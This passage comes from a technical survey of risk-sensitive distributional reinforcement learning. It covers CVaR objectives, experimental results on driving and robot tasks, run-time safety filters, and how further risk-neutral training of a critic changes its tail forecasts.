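That advice is unnecessary if the learned function takes the threshold as an input. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) learn values for every state, action and remaining threshold in one run. For a given α, the user then chooses the starting threshold that gives the highest static CVaR. A low α leads to a low starting threshold. When the threshold exceeds every possible return, minimising the shortfall is the same as maximising the mean, so the same learned values also cover risk-neutral behaviour.

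Their main contribution concerns the learning signal. In Bäuerle and Ott's version, the agent receives nothing until the end, when it pays the final shortfall, and it is hard to learn which of many earlier actions caused it. In tasks without a fixed end the difficulty is worse. Every reward along the way is 0 and each update shrinks the values by γ, so updates that start from any bounded set of values drive all of them to 0. Muni and colleagues instead pay the agent at each step for the change in its shortfall:

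s⁺ − (s − r)⁺

where s⁺ is s if that is positive and 0 otherwise. An agent that needs 10 and earns 4 receives 4. One that needs 3 and earns 4 receives only 3, and one that has already passed its threshold receives nothing for a further gain. Added up with discounting, these payments equal the starting threshold (if positive) minus the final shortfall, so the best plan stays the same. The values are now bounded, and repeated updates converge from any bounded start.

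The method was tested on a simulated robot that loses 1 point per move and 10 for entering a crater. One training run with 5,000 threshold levels produced policies for α from 0.01 to 1. Each transition can update all 5,000 levels because the reward determines each level's next threshold. At lower α, the robot more often took a longer route with fewer craters, and its CVaR was higher than the risk-neutral policy's. The test used a small map and a lookup table, so it is still unclear how well a neural network would learn these values.

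Sparse feedback also affects methods that adjust a policy directly. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) points out that ordinary CVaR training uses only the worst runs, a problem known as "blindness to success". At α = 0.05, the agent ignores 95% of its runs, including the successful ones.

Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, keep the whole return distribution and add the accumulated reward, which they call stock, to the state. The stock is the remaining threshold with its sign reversed. They cite Marthe and colleagues' finding that distributional methods without stock can optimise only what ordinary value learning already could, and they prove that adding stock lets these methods optimise static CVaR and several other goals. Their agent, which adds stock to QR-DQN, learned to finish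 the Atari game Pong with a range of scores, which the user chose by changing only the initial stock. *Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation* (2025) also extends the state to optimise functions of the total reward's distribution, though Muni and colleagues observe that its learning signal is as sparse as Bäuerle and Ott's.

A designer may want to account for more than one CVaR level. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, optimise weighted mixtures of static CVaRs, which penalise shortfalls below several thresholds, one for each level. Their algorithm alternates between improving the policy and resetting the thresholds from the critic's forecast for the starting state. They prove that the score never falls from one round to the next, but this does not rule out stopping at the lower of two peaks, as in the third example. They use the dual decomposition only after training, to calculate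 how the agent's effective risk levels change during a run.

Moghimi and colleagues extend stock to other forms of discounting, such as hyperbolic discounting, where a reward k steps ahead is weighted by 1/(1 + k). Waiting one more step halves the reward's value at first but reduces it by only an eleventh after nine steps. The stock update must then divide by a factor that changes with time, and the policy must depend on time as well as stock. In one grid problem, each combination of three risk attitudes and two kinds of discounting had a different best destination. For tasks without a fixed end, they follow the cautious policy up to a chosen horizon and then switch to a risk-neutral one. They argue that distant rewards become so small that a smooth utility function is nearly linear over them. This argument doesn't directly apply to CVaR, because the shortfall function has a corner at the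 threshold.

All these methods need accurate rewards, because errors in the rewards accumulate in the threshold. This is a particular concern for *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), which estimates rewards from people's judgements, some of them corrupted, and subtracts those rewards from a running threshold.

### Judging a plan from its start

Planning researchers call a criterion resolute if the agent commits to one policy at the start and judges it by the distribution of the total return. Static CVaR is resolute, unlike dynamic CVaR. *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making Under Risk* (Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib, 2026) illustrates the difference with an agent that can pay for protection. The protected plan returns 20 with probability 0.99 and −110 otherwise, and the unprotected plan returns 40 with probability 0.9 and −100 otherwise.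 At α = 0.1, the CVaR is 7 with protection and −100 without it. Someone who compared only the first step would skip the protection because it has an immediate cost. A distributional critic would avoid this mistake because it forecasts the total return, and the agent has no later choice that could make the forecast wrong.

Their planning algorithm is designed for the resolute goal but begins with a step-by-step rule. It summarises each return distribution in slices and, in every state, picks the action with the best weighted slices. It then computes the finished plan's true score from the start and tries changing one action at a time, keeping any change that raises the score. In Lim and Malik's third example, testing these changes would find the gamble.

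The algorithm misses better plans in a betting problem. The agent starts with 5 units and may bet up to 5 units at each of ten stages. A bet of b wins b with probability 0.7, wins 10b with probability 0.05 and loses b with probability 0.25. The cost is 100 minus the final wealth. At α = 0.2, the algorithm's plan costs exactly 95 in every case because it never bets. Two earlier plans by Rigter and colleagues have an average cost of about 91.8 in their worst fifth of runs. No single change to its plan could have led the algorithm to this result, because one bet on its own loses a quarter of the time, enough to fill the worst fifth, while ten small bets partly offset each other. Even betting 1 unit at every stage would lower the average cost in the worst fifth to about 93. The algorithm still reports a gap of practically zero from the optimum, because its guarantee strictly applies only to the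 sliced version of the problem.

### What the repairs put into the weights

Each repair puts something about the designer's attitude to risk into training, but they differ in how much.

| Method | Added to the learned function's inputs | Where α acts |
|---|---|---|
| Lim and Malik | Nothing | On the thresholds in the training target, and so on the weights |
| Moghimi and Ku | Reward earned so far and accumulated discount | On the function that scores actions during training, and so on the weights |
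| Muni and colleagues | Remaining threshold | On the starting threshold only |
| Pires and colleagues, when used for CVaR | Stock | On the initial stock only |

When the threshold is an input, the weights don't depend on α, so a designer can change α after training without making the forecasts wrong. The running threshold is also kept outside the weights, as a number that the program updates by subtraction and division. The weights do depend on the goal of small shortfalls, because the training target assumes an agent that will keep minimising them. Muni and colleagues' table also stores only one expected shortfall per entry, so a designer who later wanted Wang's rule or exponential utility could not compute it from the table. Pires and colleagues' critic stores full distributions, but they describe the returns of an agent that minimises shortfalls.

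A designer could train the critic risk-neutrally and apply the threshold only at deployment. This works in Lim and Malik's third example, where the gamble also has the higher mean, so the risk-neutral forecast is correct. It fails whenever the forecast is based on taking a later gamble that the cautious agent would refuse, as in the previous section's example, where the agent wrongly took a certain 3.

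Exponential utility needs no threshold. Without discounting, exp(−λ × total) is the product of a factor for past rewards and a factor for future ones. The past factor multiplies every option's score by the same amount and cannot change their order, so the best choice at each step is also the best choice for the whole plan. With discounting, the designer must multiply λ by γ after every step. Exponential utility removes the need for memory of past rewards, but the weights still depend on the risk rule because the training target must use the same rule to choose the next action, with λ either fixed or supplied as an input.

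## How much safer have such agents been in tests?

Researchers have tested cautious distributional agents mainly in games, driving simulators and small robots. Most were safer than their baselines on at least some measures. But few of the tests isolate the effect of a risk rule added at deployment, because many of the agents also trained with the rule and some had a separate system that blocked dangerous actions. A clean test would run one trained critic under two rules and count the failures under each.

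### Six Atari games

In 2018, Dabney and colleagues tested several risk rules on Asterix, Assault, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Q*bert and Space Invaders. Their IQN agents used each rule both to choose actions and to compute the training target. Two cautious variants scored clearly higher than the risk-neutral agent on Asterix and Assault. The more cautious one, CVaR at α = 0.1, scored somewhat lower than the neutral agent on Q*bert and Space Invaders. A risk-seeking version of Wang's rule scored well below the neutral agent on three of the six games.

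These are average scores, so they don't show whether the agents' worst games improved. Dabney and colleagues did not establish what caused the gains, but suggested that caution may be a useful rule of thumb for staying alive longer, which earns more points in many games. The gain on Asterix depends on the setup, since Lim and Malik's step-by-step CVaR agents did worse on that game than risk-neutral ones.

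### One driving critic under two rules

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (Mavrin and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to a clean test. It reports an experiment that trained a car to reach a destination in CARLA, a 3D driving simulator. The car earned a small reward for progress and lost 1 point for any infraction (a collision, or driving in the opposite lane or on the sidewalk). Training used no cautious rule. To encourage exploration, it included a fading bonus for actions whose high returns were widely spread, and because this bonus also influenced the training target, training was slightly optimistic rather than strictly neutral.

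Mavrin and colleagues then ran the trained network for 1,000 episodes with actions chosen by highest mean, and for another 1,000 with actions chosen by highest 0.1 quantile.

| Measure | Highest mean | Highest 0.1 quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Total distance | 98.66 km | 104.69 km |
| Distance per opposite-lane infraction | 1.35 km | 4.55 km |
| Distance per collision with a fixed object | 3.54 km | No collisions |
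| Distance per collision with a pedestrian | 16.41 km | 52.33 km |
| Distance per collision with a car | 1.53 km | 0.70 km |
| Average impact of a collision with a car | 1,079 | 497 |

Mavrin and colleagues conclude that the quantile rule made the car significantly safer on almost every measure, but the total number of infractions was about the same as under the mean. Dividing the distances gives about 150 collisions with cars under the quantile rule and about 65 under the mean. Across all types of collision, the figures are about 152 and 98. There were fewer lane infractions under the quantile rule, and adding them brings the totals to roughly 175 and 170.

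The reward may explain this. Every infraction carried the same 1-point penalty, so the returns did not distinguish hitting a pedestrian from drifting into the opposite lane, or a hard collision from a gentle one. A risk rule guards only against outcomes that the reward penalizes, and in proportion to the penalty.

Zhang and colleagues also ran one critic under several rules in their boat tests, and their results were mixed too. The worst-case rule did slightly better than the mean, but CVaR at 0.25 did far worse. Adding caution at deployment can therefore improve results a little or make them much worse, depending on the rule and its setting.

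### Caution that a user or program can adjust

In *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (2021), Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues trained an IQN agent to cross and merge at simulated junctions where obstacles hid some of the traffic. The algorithm drew a new CVaR level between 0 and 1 for each training episode, and afterwards a user could pick any level without retraining. The agent therefore used CVaR during both training and deployment.

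A separate program checked every action under pessimistic assumptions, such as a hidden car approaching at full speed. If the action might leave the agent's car unable either to stop in time or to clear the junction, the program replaced it with an emergency manoeuvre. The agent gained 1 point for crossing and lost 1 point whenever the program replaced an action.

Because of this check, no agent collided in the 30 test scenarios. The results therefore compare how long each agent took to cross and how harshly the program intervened, measured by the squared jerk (sudden change in acceleration) of its emergency manoeuvres. The table covers traffic in which few other drivers gave way.

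| Agent | Time, accurate sensors | Interference, accurate sensors | Time, noisy sensors | Interference, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQN, fastest α | 9.8 s | 25.0 | 8.8 s | 43.1 |
| IQN, α with least interference | 11.7 s | 10.0 | 11.1 s | 25.5 |
| DQN | 20.0 s | 10.8 | 21.4 s | 14.2 |
| Hand-written rules | 7.7 s | 83.6 | 7.8 s | 92.3 |

Lowering α generally made the IQN agent slower and reduced the interference, as a user would want. With accurate sensors, the IQN setting that needed the least interference needed about as little as DQN and crossed in 60% of DQN's time. With noisy sensors, it needed almost twice as much interference as DQN. Kamran and colleagues picked the best of ten α values for each measure from the test results, which favours IQN. Risk aversion alone cannot explain the differences between the two agents, because DQN maximises the average return and was still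 the slowest agent.

Other navigation systems adjust α automatically as they move. ART-IQN, designed for a small drone, bases the adjustment on the spread of the lower half of the predicted returns, while a boat controller by Lin and colleagues bases it on the distance to obstacles. In Zhang and colleagues' boat tests with an ordinary IQN critic, neither kind of adjustment clearly did better than choosing actions by their mean predicted return.

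### Recent driving results

The largest improvements in driving come from systems that combine a risk measure with other protections. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, trained a simulated car to cross junctions without traffic lights. Their system trains an actor on CVaR at α = 0.25, so the actor learns to be cautious during training. It also has five critics and a safety filter, which predicts distances to other vehicles and the road edge and corrects actions that would bring the car too close. The filter becomes stricter when the critics' predictions differ or when the bad outcomes they predict vary widely, and more lenient otherwise.

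Li and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. A violation is an episode that ended in a collision or a broken traffic rule.

| Version | Success, mixed routes | Violations, mixed routes | Success, dense left turns | Violations, dense left turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with several critics | 78.9% | 15.2% | 73.2% | 28.5% |
| CVaR training, no filter | 89.4% | 10.1% | 83.3% | 15.5% |
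| Filter with fixed strictness | 9.2% | 4.6% | 8.5% | 3.4% |
| Full system | 92.3% | 4.5% | 86.3% | 7.9% |

Without any filter, the CVaR-trained version had a third fewer violations than SAC on mixed routes and almost half as many in dense traffic. Some of this improvement may come from learning whole distributions, because the two agents differ in their type of critic as well as their objective. Adding the adaptive filter roughly halved the remaining violations. The fixed filter also kept violations low, but mostly by holding the car back so much that the car ran out of time in more than 86% of episodes.

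Li and colleagues also varied α. The neutral setting, α = 1, led to more violations, while α = 0.1 made the car treat ordinary traffic as dangerous and freeze. Even at the best setting, the full system committed a violation in about one episode in 22 on mixed routes and one in 13 in dense traffic, which is far too often for a public road.

### When bad outcomes are too rare

A cautious rule can respond to a hazard only if the critic predicts it. If an action fails on average once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 37% chance of no failures in the first 1,000 attempts, and the agent would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one. Until a failure occurs, the critic learns only from successes, and lowering α makes no difference.

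Tests of the finished agent can also include too few episodes to measure rare failures. If an agent completes 1,000 episodes without a failure, its true failure rate could still be around 0.3%. A user worried about one disaster in 100,000 episodes would learn almost nothing from such a test.

Caution during training can make the shortage of data worse. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) tested agents in a small maze with two routes to a goal. On the short route, a guard occasionally appeared and imposed a very high cost, while the long route had a fixed, acceptable cost. When the guard appeared rarely enough, a risk-neutral agent took the short route, but an agent trained to limit the CVaR of its costs took neither. McCarthy and colleagues think the second agent overestimated the cost of the long route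 because it had explored too little.

The remedy is to use separate policies for exploring and for final use. The exploring policy relies on optimistic estimates of reward and cost, so the agent tries unfamiliar routes. The policy it is learning remains risk-averse. With this change, the agent found the long route. A designer can therefore make the agent explore more boldly without making its final policy less risk-averse, although it may have more accidents while it learns.

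### When only one critic predicts the crash

Training several critics on the same task can help with rare failures because one critic may predict a danger that the others don't. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) does this to train a small off-road car to drive fast. It pools the predictions of several distributional critics into one distribution and trains the actor on that distribution's CVaR. The car also starts with a low speed limit, which the algorithm raises as the pooled CVaR at higher speeds improves.

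Pooling the critics' distributions before computing CVaR gives more weight to a low prediction from a single critic. Suppose four of five critics predict a certain return of 20, while the fifth predicts −10 or 20 with equal probability. The pooled distribution has a 10% chance of −10, so its mean is 17, but its CVaR at α = 0.2 is 5. Computing each critic's CVaR first and then averaging would give 14. Stachowicz and Levine prove that pooling first never gives a higher score than averaging the CVaRs. Li and colleagues' actor uses the less cautious method, averaging the five CVaRs, and their filter responds separately to disagreement between the critics.

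In one simulated run, the car was about to roll over, and only one critic predicted a substantial chance of failure. The mean of the pooled distribution stayed high, while the average of its worst 10% dropped sharply. The car still rolled over. A risk measure can thus reveal a danger that barely affects the mean, but it may do so too late for the agent to act.

The full method had far fewer rollovers than SAC over five training runs per version. The table gives the average number of failures during 250,000 training steps and the car's speed at the end.

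| Version | Failures, flat ground | Final speed, flat ground | Failures, bumpy ground | Final speed, bumpy ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 m/s | 363 | 4.23 m/s |
| RACER without uncertainty estimates | 122 | 6.10 m/s | 165 | 4.60 m/s |
| RACER without the rising speed limit | 108 | 6.92 m/s | 152 | 4.67 m/s |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 m/s | 100 | 4.59 m/s |

Accounting for the critics' uncertainty cut failures by about 40% on both surfaces compared with leaving it out. The cautious car also ended up faster than one trained with SAC. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that a critic can estimate ordinary driving better when it has fewer extreme failures to fit. But being more cautious still, by training on only the worst 5% of returns or less, made the car much slower.

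The RACER experiments also included training a real car, one tenth of normal size, on an outdoor course. RACER had two failures during training, both at low speed, while SAC had four, including two above 2 metres per second. RACER's final speed was 3.32 metres per second, compared with 2.92 for SAC. The failure counts are too small to establish a rate, but they are consistent with the simulations. Because RACER uses its risk measure to train the actor, a designer can't tell from either set of results how well the same critics would work with a rule added only at deployment.

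### When the agent leaves familiar conditions

Critics in an ensemble learn to agree on their training data, but nothing makes them agree elsewhere, so their disagreement is a useful but not a reliable sign that a situation is unfamiliar. Critics with similar designs and the same experience can make the same mistake. If they all wrongly predict a safe outcome, pooling their predictions does not reveal the danger.

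Li and colleagues describe in detail one case where three crashed cars blocked part of a junction, which rarely if ever happened in training. The measured uncertainty rose sharply, and the safety filter made the car brake, creep round the wreckage and give way to another vehicle before finishing the turn. This is a single run, and the filter also received the positions of the crashed cars directly, so it could keep its distance even if the critics had learned nothing about blocked junctions.

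In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026) studied critics outside their training conditions more systematically. They trained walking robots on flat ground in simulation, then tested them with added weights and on slippery or rocky ground. The robots received no rewards during the tests. Instead, the researchers froze the critic and adjusted the actor towards actions the critic rated more highly.

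The critic was still useful, and this simple adjustment raised the average score from 11.2 to 12.3 for a four-legged robot facing eight combinations of extra weight and difficult ground. But Alfarra and colleagues found that the adjustment could become unstable under severe changes, when the actor moved towards actions that the critic overrated. Their full method, TEMPO, reached 14.1. It adds a bonus for actions with a broad predicted return distribution and trains more on states with low predicted values. On a real robot with weights attached to two of its legs, TEMPO raised the score for following speed commands from 89.8 to 98.7, out of a possible 150.

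The bonus works almost against caution. CVaR usually marks an action down when its returns are widely spread, whereas TEMPO favours broad predictions to avoid relying on the critic's overconfident ones. In unfamiliar conditions, a narrow prediction may mean only that the critic is confidently wrong. A CVaR rule would then favour the action with the narrow prediction, even if it was more dangerous. Alfarra and colleagues did not test a risk rule, so their results suggest this failure but don't show how often it would occur.

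### Intervening at run time or fine-tuning for risk

If a trained robot takes dangerous routes, its designer can add a safeguard that operates while the robot runs, or train the robot further to avoid risk. *Risk-Triggered Search* (Deng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on five simulated tasks. Its safeguard uses separate risk predictors rather than a return distribution. The predictors learn from examples labelled as safe or unsafe or, in tasks where the robot has to touch objects, from measured distances to hazards.

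The method leaves the original controller unchanged and works as follows:

1. The controller proposes a short plan from camera images.
2. A world model, a network that predicts the results of actions, works out what would happen.
3. The risk predictor scores each stage of the predicted future.
4. If every stage is below a risk threshold, the robot carries out the plan.
5. Otherwise, the program searches for other plans and picks the acceptable one closest to the original. If it finds none, it stops the robot or uses a low-risk fallback.

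This method resembles a risk rule in that a designer can change the threshold without retraining the controller. The table compares the method with the original controller and with a version fine-tuned for risk. A safe arrival means the robot reached its goal without breaking a safety limit.

| Task | Safe arrivals: original | Safe arrivals: fine-tuned | Safe arrivals: search | Violations: original | Violations: fine-tuned | Violations: search |
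|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom (navigation) | 75.5% | 76.7% | 88.2% | 21.5% | 21.3% | 2.3% |
| Reacher (jointed arm) | 8.5% | 10.3% | 50.2% | 84.5% | 73.7% | 37.8% |
| PointMaze (unseen mazes) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 77.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 8.6% |
| Cube (moving an object) | 97.5% | 99.0% | 97.9% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| PushT (pushing an object) | 75.6% | 71.3% | 75.7% | 16.5% | 17.5% | 15.4% |

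Searching at run time was much better than fine-tuning on the first three tasks. On Reacher, fine-tuning also lowered the robot's overall success rate, counting both safe and unsafe successes, from 81.5% to 48.2%. Caution may not have caused the drop, because further training that only imitated demonstrations also lowered the rate, to 55.3%.

The advantage largely disappeared when the robot had to handle objects. On the full sets of tasks, the gains over the original controller were only 0.40 percentage points on Cube and 0.04 on PushT. Deng and colleagues highlight larger gains of 2.08 and 4.17 points, but these come from small groups of tasks that start near hazards. Fine-tuning gave the best result on Cube, and on PushT a search that did not account for risk had more safe arrivals, at 77.9%.

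Another run-time method, which switches to a recovery mode when it detects danger, had fewer violations than risk-triggered search on each of the first three tasks. It reached the goal safely as often as the search did on Reacher, but far less often on PointMaze (58.1% against 77.3%). A designer who cares only about avoiding violations might therefore prefer the recovery method, but one who also needs the robot to finish its work would often choose the search.

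The accuracy of the risk predictor limits how safe the search can be. At the thresholds Deng and colleagues report, the predictor detected between 91% and 96% of hazardous plans on four tasks but only 79% on Cube, where fine-tuning did better. In unseen mazes, the safe-arrival rate during development was 53.1% when the predictor used only a general summary of the image. Adding an explicit map of nearby hazards raised this to 78.1% and cut violations from 46.9% to 3.1%. With blurred images in TwoRoom, the predictor raised so many alarms near the doorway that the search achieved fewer safe arrivals than the original controller (56.5% against 62.0%).

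## What does further risk-neutral training do when it reaches only the value function?

Suppose a developer wants an already cautious agent to get a higher average reward. The agent's caution is best protected if the risk rule, here CVaR at α = 0.2, is fixed code that no gradient passes through. The agent scores a short list of actions from the critic's forecasts, so it needs no actor, and the extra training adjusts only the critic. This training cannot change the risk rule, but it can change the forecasts the rule uses to pick an action.

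### The quantile loss contains no penalty for caution

Training a policy network on average return directly pushes it toward actions with higher average returns. In the running example, the safe action returns 4, and the risky one returns −10 with probability 0.2 and 20 otherwise. A network that takes the risky action with probability p has an average return of 4 + 10p, so training raises p.

Making risky look attractive does not lower the loss of a critic that learns by quantile regression, because that loss does not include the agent's preference between actions. Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023) note in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* that only the true quantiles at level τ minimise the expected loss for that level. For risky, the best forecast at every level below 0.2 is therefore −10, whether the agent scores actions by their mean, by CVaR or by exponential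 utility.

The loss also corrects estimates that have become too optimistic. If the estimate at level 0.1 has drifted up from −10 to 0, the average change with the earlier step size of 0.5 is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.45 = −0.05 per update, so the estimate falls back to −10.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, prove how fast such errors disappear when a critic stores its quantiles in a table, the policy is fixed and every step updates every state. With a constant step size, the influence of the starting forecasts shrinks by a constant factor over equal stretches of training, until only sampling noise is left.

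Training on the original rewards would therefore erase, at the same geometric rate, any caution stored in the forecasts, such as the value of −4 that a harsher penalty for losses produced earlier. A risk rule in the code is not part of the starting forecasts, so training the critic cannot remove it.

Training pulls estimates of extreme quantiles towards their true values more weakly. The proof relies on a minimum pull proportional to τ(1 − τ), which is 0.25 at the median and about 0.01 at level 0.01. Random fluctuations are also smaller at extreme quantiles, so Cheng and colleagues can still prove a good overall rate. But a cautious agent depends on quantiles that may be among the slowest to correct.

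### Bolder behaviour under the same rule

An agent with a fixed rule may start taking a gamble it used to refuse if it comes to expect fewer failures. If practice cuts the risky action's failure rate from 0.2 to 0.05, losses make up only a quarter of the worst fifth of its returns, and its CVaR rises from −10 to 12.5. The agent switches to the risky action once the predicted failure rate drops below about 0.107.

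Someone who only watched the agent might conclude that training had worn its caution away. Raising α to 0.5 would have produced the same behaviour for a different reason:

| Situation | Predicted failure rate | α | CVaR of risky | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.2 | 0.2 | −10 | Safe |
| Changed predictions | 0.05 | 0.2 | 12.5 | Risky |
| Changed rule | 0.2 | 0.5 | 8 | Risky |

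A second gamble can show which explanation is correct. If another action has the same payoffs and still fails one time in five, an agent whose predictions changed will refuse it, while an agent whose rule changed will accept it.

Tests of language models can hold the predictions fixed by stating the odds. In one question used by Dhoot and colleagues, the first option has a 14% chance of losing $70,000 and an 86% chance of gaining $28,000. The second has a 22% chance of losing $70,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. If a model switches from the first option to the second after further training, the change cannot be explained simply by a new estimate of the odds, because they are given in the question. Another version of the test replaces the numbers with words such as "likely", so a changed answer could reflect either a new attitude to risk or a new reading of the word.

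Changing the predictions is harmless only if the new ones are correct. A developer might continue training in a simulator where failures are rarer than in the real world. The critic would learn the simulator's failure rate, so the agent would take gambles in the real world that it would reject under the same rule if its predictions were correct.

The quantile loss offers some protection here, because estimates of low quantiles rise more slowly than they can fall. After the failure rate drops to 0.05, the estimate at level 0.1 rises by 0.025 per update on average, at the same step size as before, so it takes about 1,200 updates to go from −10 to 20. If the failure rate then went back to 0.2, the estimate would fall back to −10 in about 600 updates.

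### Assumptions behind the argument

The argument requires a loss that only the true distribution minimises, but some critics are trained with other losses. *DVPO* (2025), a method for training language models, adds several terms to the critic's quantile loss. Some favour particular shapes in the lower and upper tails, and another penalises persistent underestimates of the return. In a tabular critic, giving more weight to the loss at low quantile levels would not by itself change the best forecast, because each quantile's loss can be minimised separately. A term that rewards a particular shape can change it, which builds the developer's attitude to risk into the forecasts.

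Small rounding errors can also build up, because the critic learns from its own predictions. Rowland and colleagues bound the error that remains after training on a fixed policy. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ is 0.9 and the critic has 200 quantiles, the bound allows an average error of 0.5 across all quantile levels. In the worst case, all of that error would be in the bottom fifth, and CVaR at level 0.2 would be off by 2.5.

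These errors can make a critic too optimistic. In one of their examples, the agent moves at random between a state with a reward of 2 and a state with a reward of −1. A critic with only two quantiles converges to a 50% probability of a return of 20, which the agent could get only by staying in the better state forever. The error then spreads to the lower quantile. More training would not help, because the critic has already converged. A critic with 100 quantiles came very close to the true distribution.

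Even an exact loss can leave a quantile estimate undetermined. If the risky action fails exactly one time in ten, then 10% of its returns lie below any number between −10 and 20. All of those numbers minimise the loss at level 0.1, so the estimate can move among them. An agent with five quantiles and α = 0.2 uses only the estimate at that level, so its choice of action would depend on which of those values the estimate happened to have.

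The "true distribution" is the distribution of returns under the target policy. If that policy is risk-neutral, a cautious agent can still get the misleading forecasts of its later choices described earlier.

### Three kinds of risk-neutral training

Training for average return could mean at least three things, which have very different effects on the lower tail.

The mildest option is to keep the distributional loss and choose the next action in the training target by its mean return. The critic then keeps learning about bad outcomes, and the argument above applies.

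Another option is to train only the mean of the forecast. Let the critic store N quantiles θ₁ to θ_N for an action, with mean m, and let y be the training target. The loss and its gradient are

L = ½(y − m)²

∂L/∂θᵢ = −(y − m)/N

The gradient does not depend on i, so it is the same for every quantile. Each update shifts the whole distribution by a single amount without changing its shape. The same holds for any loss that depends on the quantiles only through their mean.

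The critic's estimate of the tail therefore becomes inaccurate. When the risky action's failure rate falls from 0.2 to 0.05, its mean rises from 14 to 18.5. Mean-only training adds 4.5 to every quantile, so the critic now predicts −5.5 with probability 0.2 and 24.5 otherwise. The estimated CVaR at 0.2 is −5.5, so the agent keeps refusing the action, although the action's true CVaR is 12.5.

A stale tail estimate is more dangerous when the risk grows but the mean stays the same. Suppose a third action returns 6 with probability 0.2 and 16 otherwise. Its mean is 14 and its CVaR at 0.2 is 6, so the agent prefers it to a guaranteed return of 4. Then conditions change, and the action returns −100 with probability 0.05 and 20 otherwise. The mean is still 14, but the true CVaR is now −10. Under mean-only training with small steps, the rare large decreases in the critic's estimates and the frequent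 small increases cancel out. The critic's CVaR estimate therefore stays at about 6, and the agent keeps choosing this action over the guaranteed 4.

The third option trains every sample of the forecast towards the mean. Agrawalla, Nauman and Kumar (2026), in *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?*, studied critics that start from a random number and move it in small steps to a predicted return. Under distributional training, different starting numbers lead to different possible returns. Under mean-target training, the critic learns to bring them all to the same average. The experiment trained the same network both ways on four simulated robot tasks:

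| Task | Success, mean target | Success, distributional target | Variance of predictions, mean target | Variance of predictions, distributional target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large humanoid maze | 52% | 30% | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| Giant ant maze | 86% | 74% | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Two cubes | 72% | 72% | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Medium humanoid maze | 94% | 94% | 0.3 | 2.3 |

The average predictions were similar, but the spread was about 6 to 22 times smaller with mean targets. Agrawalla and colleagues trained each version separately and did not switch a distributional critic to mean targets. If a developer did switch, the same loss should narrow the learned distribution. CVaR would approach the mean at every α, so the risk rule would still run but would no longer make the agent cautious. Developers have a reason to switch, since success rates with mean targets were at least as high on all four tasks.

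The next table covers the two changes described above under each of the three kinds of training, assuming that training runs to completion. It gives the CVaR at 0.2 that the agent would compute for the changed action. The alternative is always a guaranteed return of 4.

| Training | Failure rate of risky falls to 0.05 | Hidden danger grows in the third action |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional loss | 12.5, takes it | −10, refuses it |
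| Mean-only loss on a table of quantiles | −5.5, refuses it | 6, takes it |
| Every sample trained towards the mean | 18.5, takes it | 14, takes it |

These figures follow from the loss functions and are not experimental results.

The mean-only result also depends on how the critic represents its forecast. A C51-style critic learns a score for each of its fixed bars and converts the scores into probabilities. Changing a bar's score changes the mean in proportion to p(z − m), where p is the bar's probability, z is its return and m is the mean. To raise the mean, training therefore moves probability from bars below the mean to bars above it.

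Suppose the risky action starts to pay 25 when it succeeds, with the failure rate still at 0.2, so its mean rises from 14 to 18. The bar at 25 barely changes because it has almost no probability. Training instead moves probability from −10 to 20 until the predicted failure rate is about 0.07. The predicted CVaR at 0.2 becomes 10, and the agent takes the risky action even though its true CVaR is still −10.

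In a neural network, the quantiles for an action share most of their weights, so the shape of the distribution can drift too. If a single feature with a value of 1 feeds two outputs through weights of −10 and 20, raising the feature to 1.1 changes the outputs from −10 and 20 to −11 and 22. This increases both the mean and the size of the predicted loss. With thousands of features, the tail could move either way.

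A developer who watches only average scores may not notice any of this. Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019) prove in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that, in many settings that use tables or linear function approximation, learning the distribution leads to exactly the same behaviour as learning the mean.

### States that a neutral agent seldom visits

Even the distributional loss can correct the critic's forecasts only where the critic has data. An agent that acts risk-neutrally during further training mostly visits the states that risk-neutral choices lead to. Suppose it takes the risky action except in 5% of steps, when it picks between the risky and safe actions at random. It then takes the safe action in 2.5% of steps. A cautious agent would reach a state three safe choices from the start in every episode, but this agent reaches it in only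 about 16 episodes out of a million.

A table keeps its old forecasts for unvisited states, which is harmless unless the environment has changed. In a neural network, updates for visited states also change the forecasts for unvisited ones. The guarantee from Cheng and colleagues does not apply here because it assumes fresh data from every state at every step.

If the agent acted cautiously during the extra training, it would stay in the states it will visit when deployed, but it would learn little about the actions it avoids. Mixing experience from cautious and risk-neutral behaviour would cover more of the states and actions the deployed agent needs to evaluate.

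Some evidence suggests that distributional critics predict returns poorly on another agent's experience. *Value Flows* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained several critics on recorded data from a simulated robot that had to close a window and a drawer, then compared their predicted returns with the real returns from 5,000 new attempts by a different trained agent. C51 produced a noisy distribution with many peaks, and CODAC, another distributional method, collapsed to a single peak. The paper's own critic had about a third of the error of the best alternative. The comparison covers only one task, but it shows that an unfamiliar policy can distort the shape of a forecast as well as its average.

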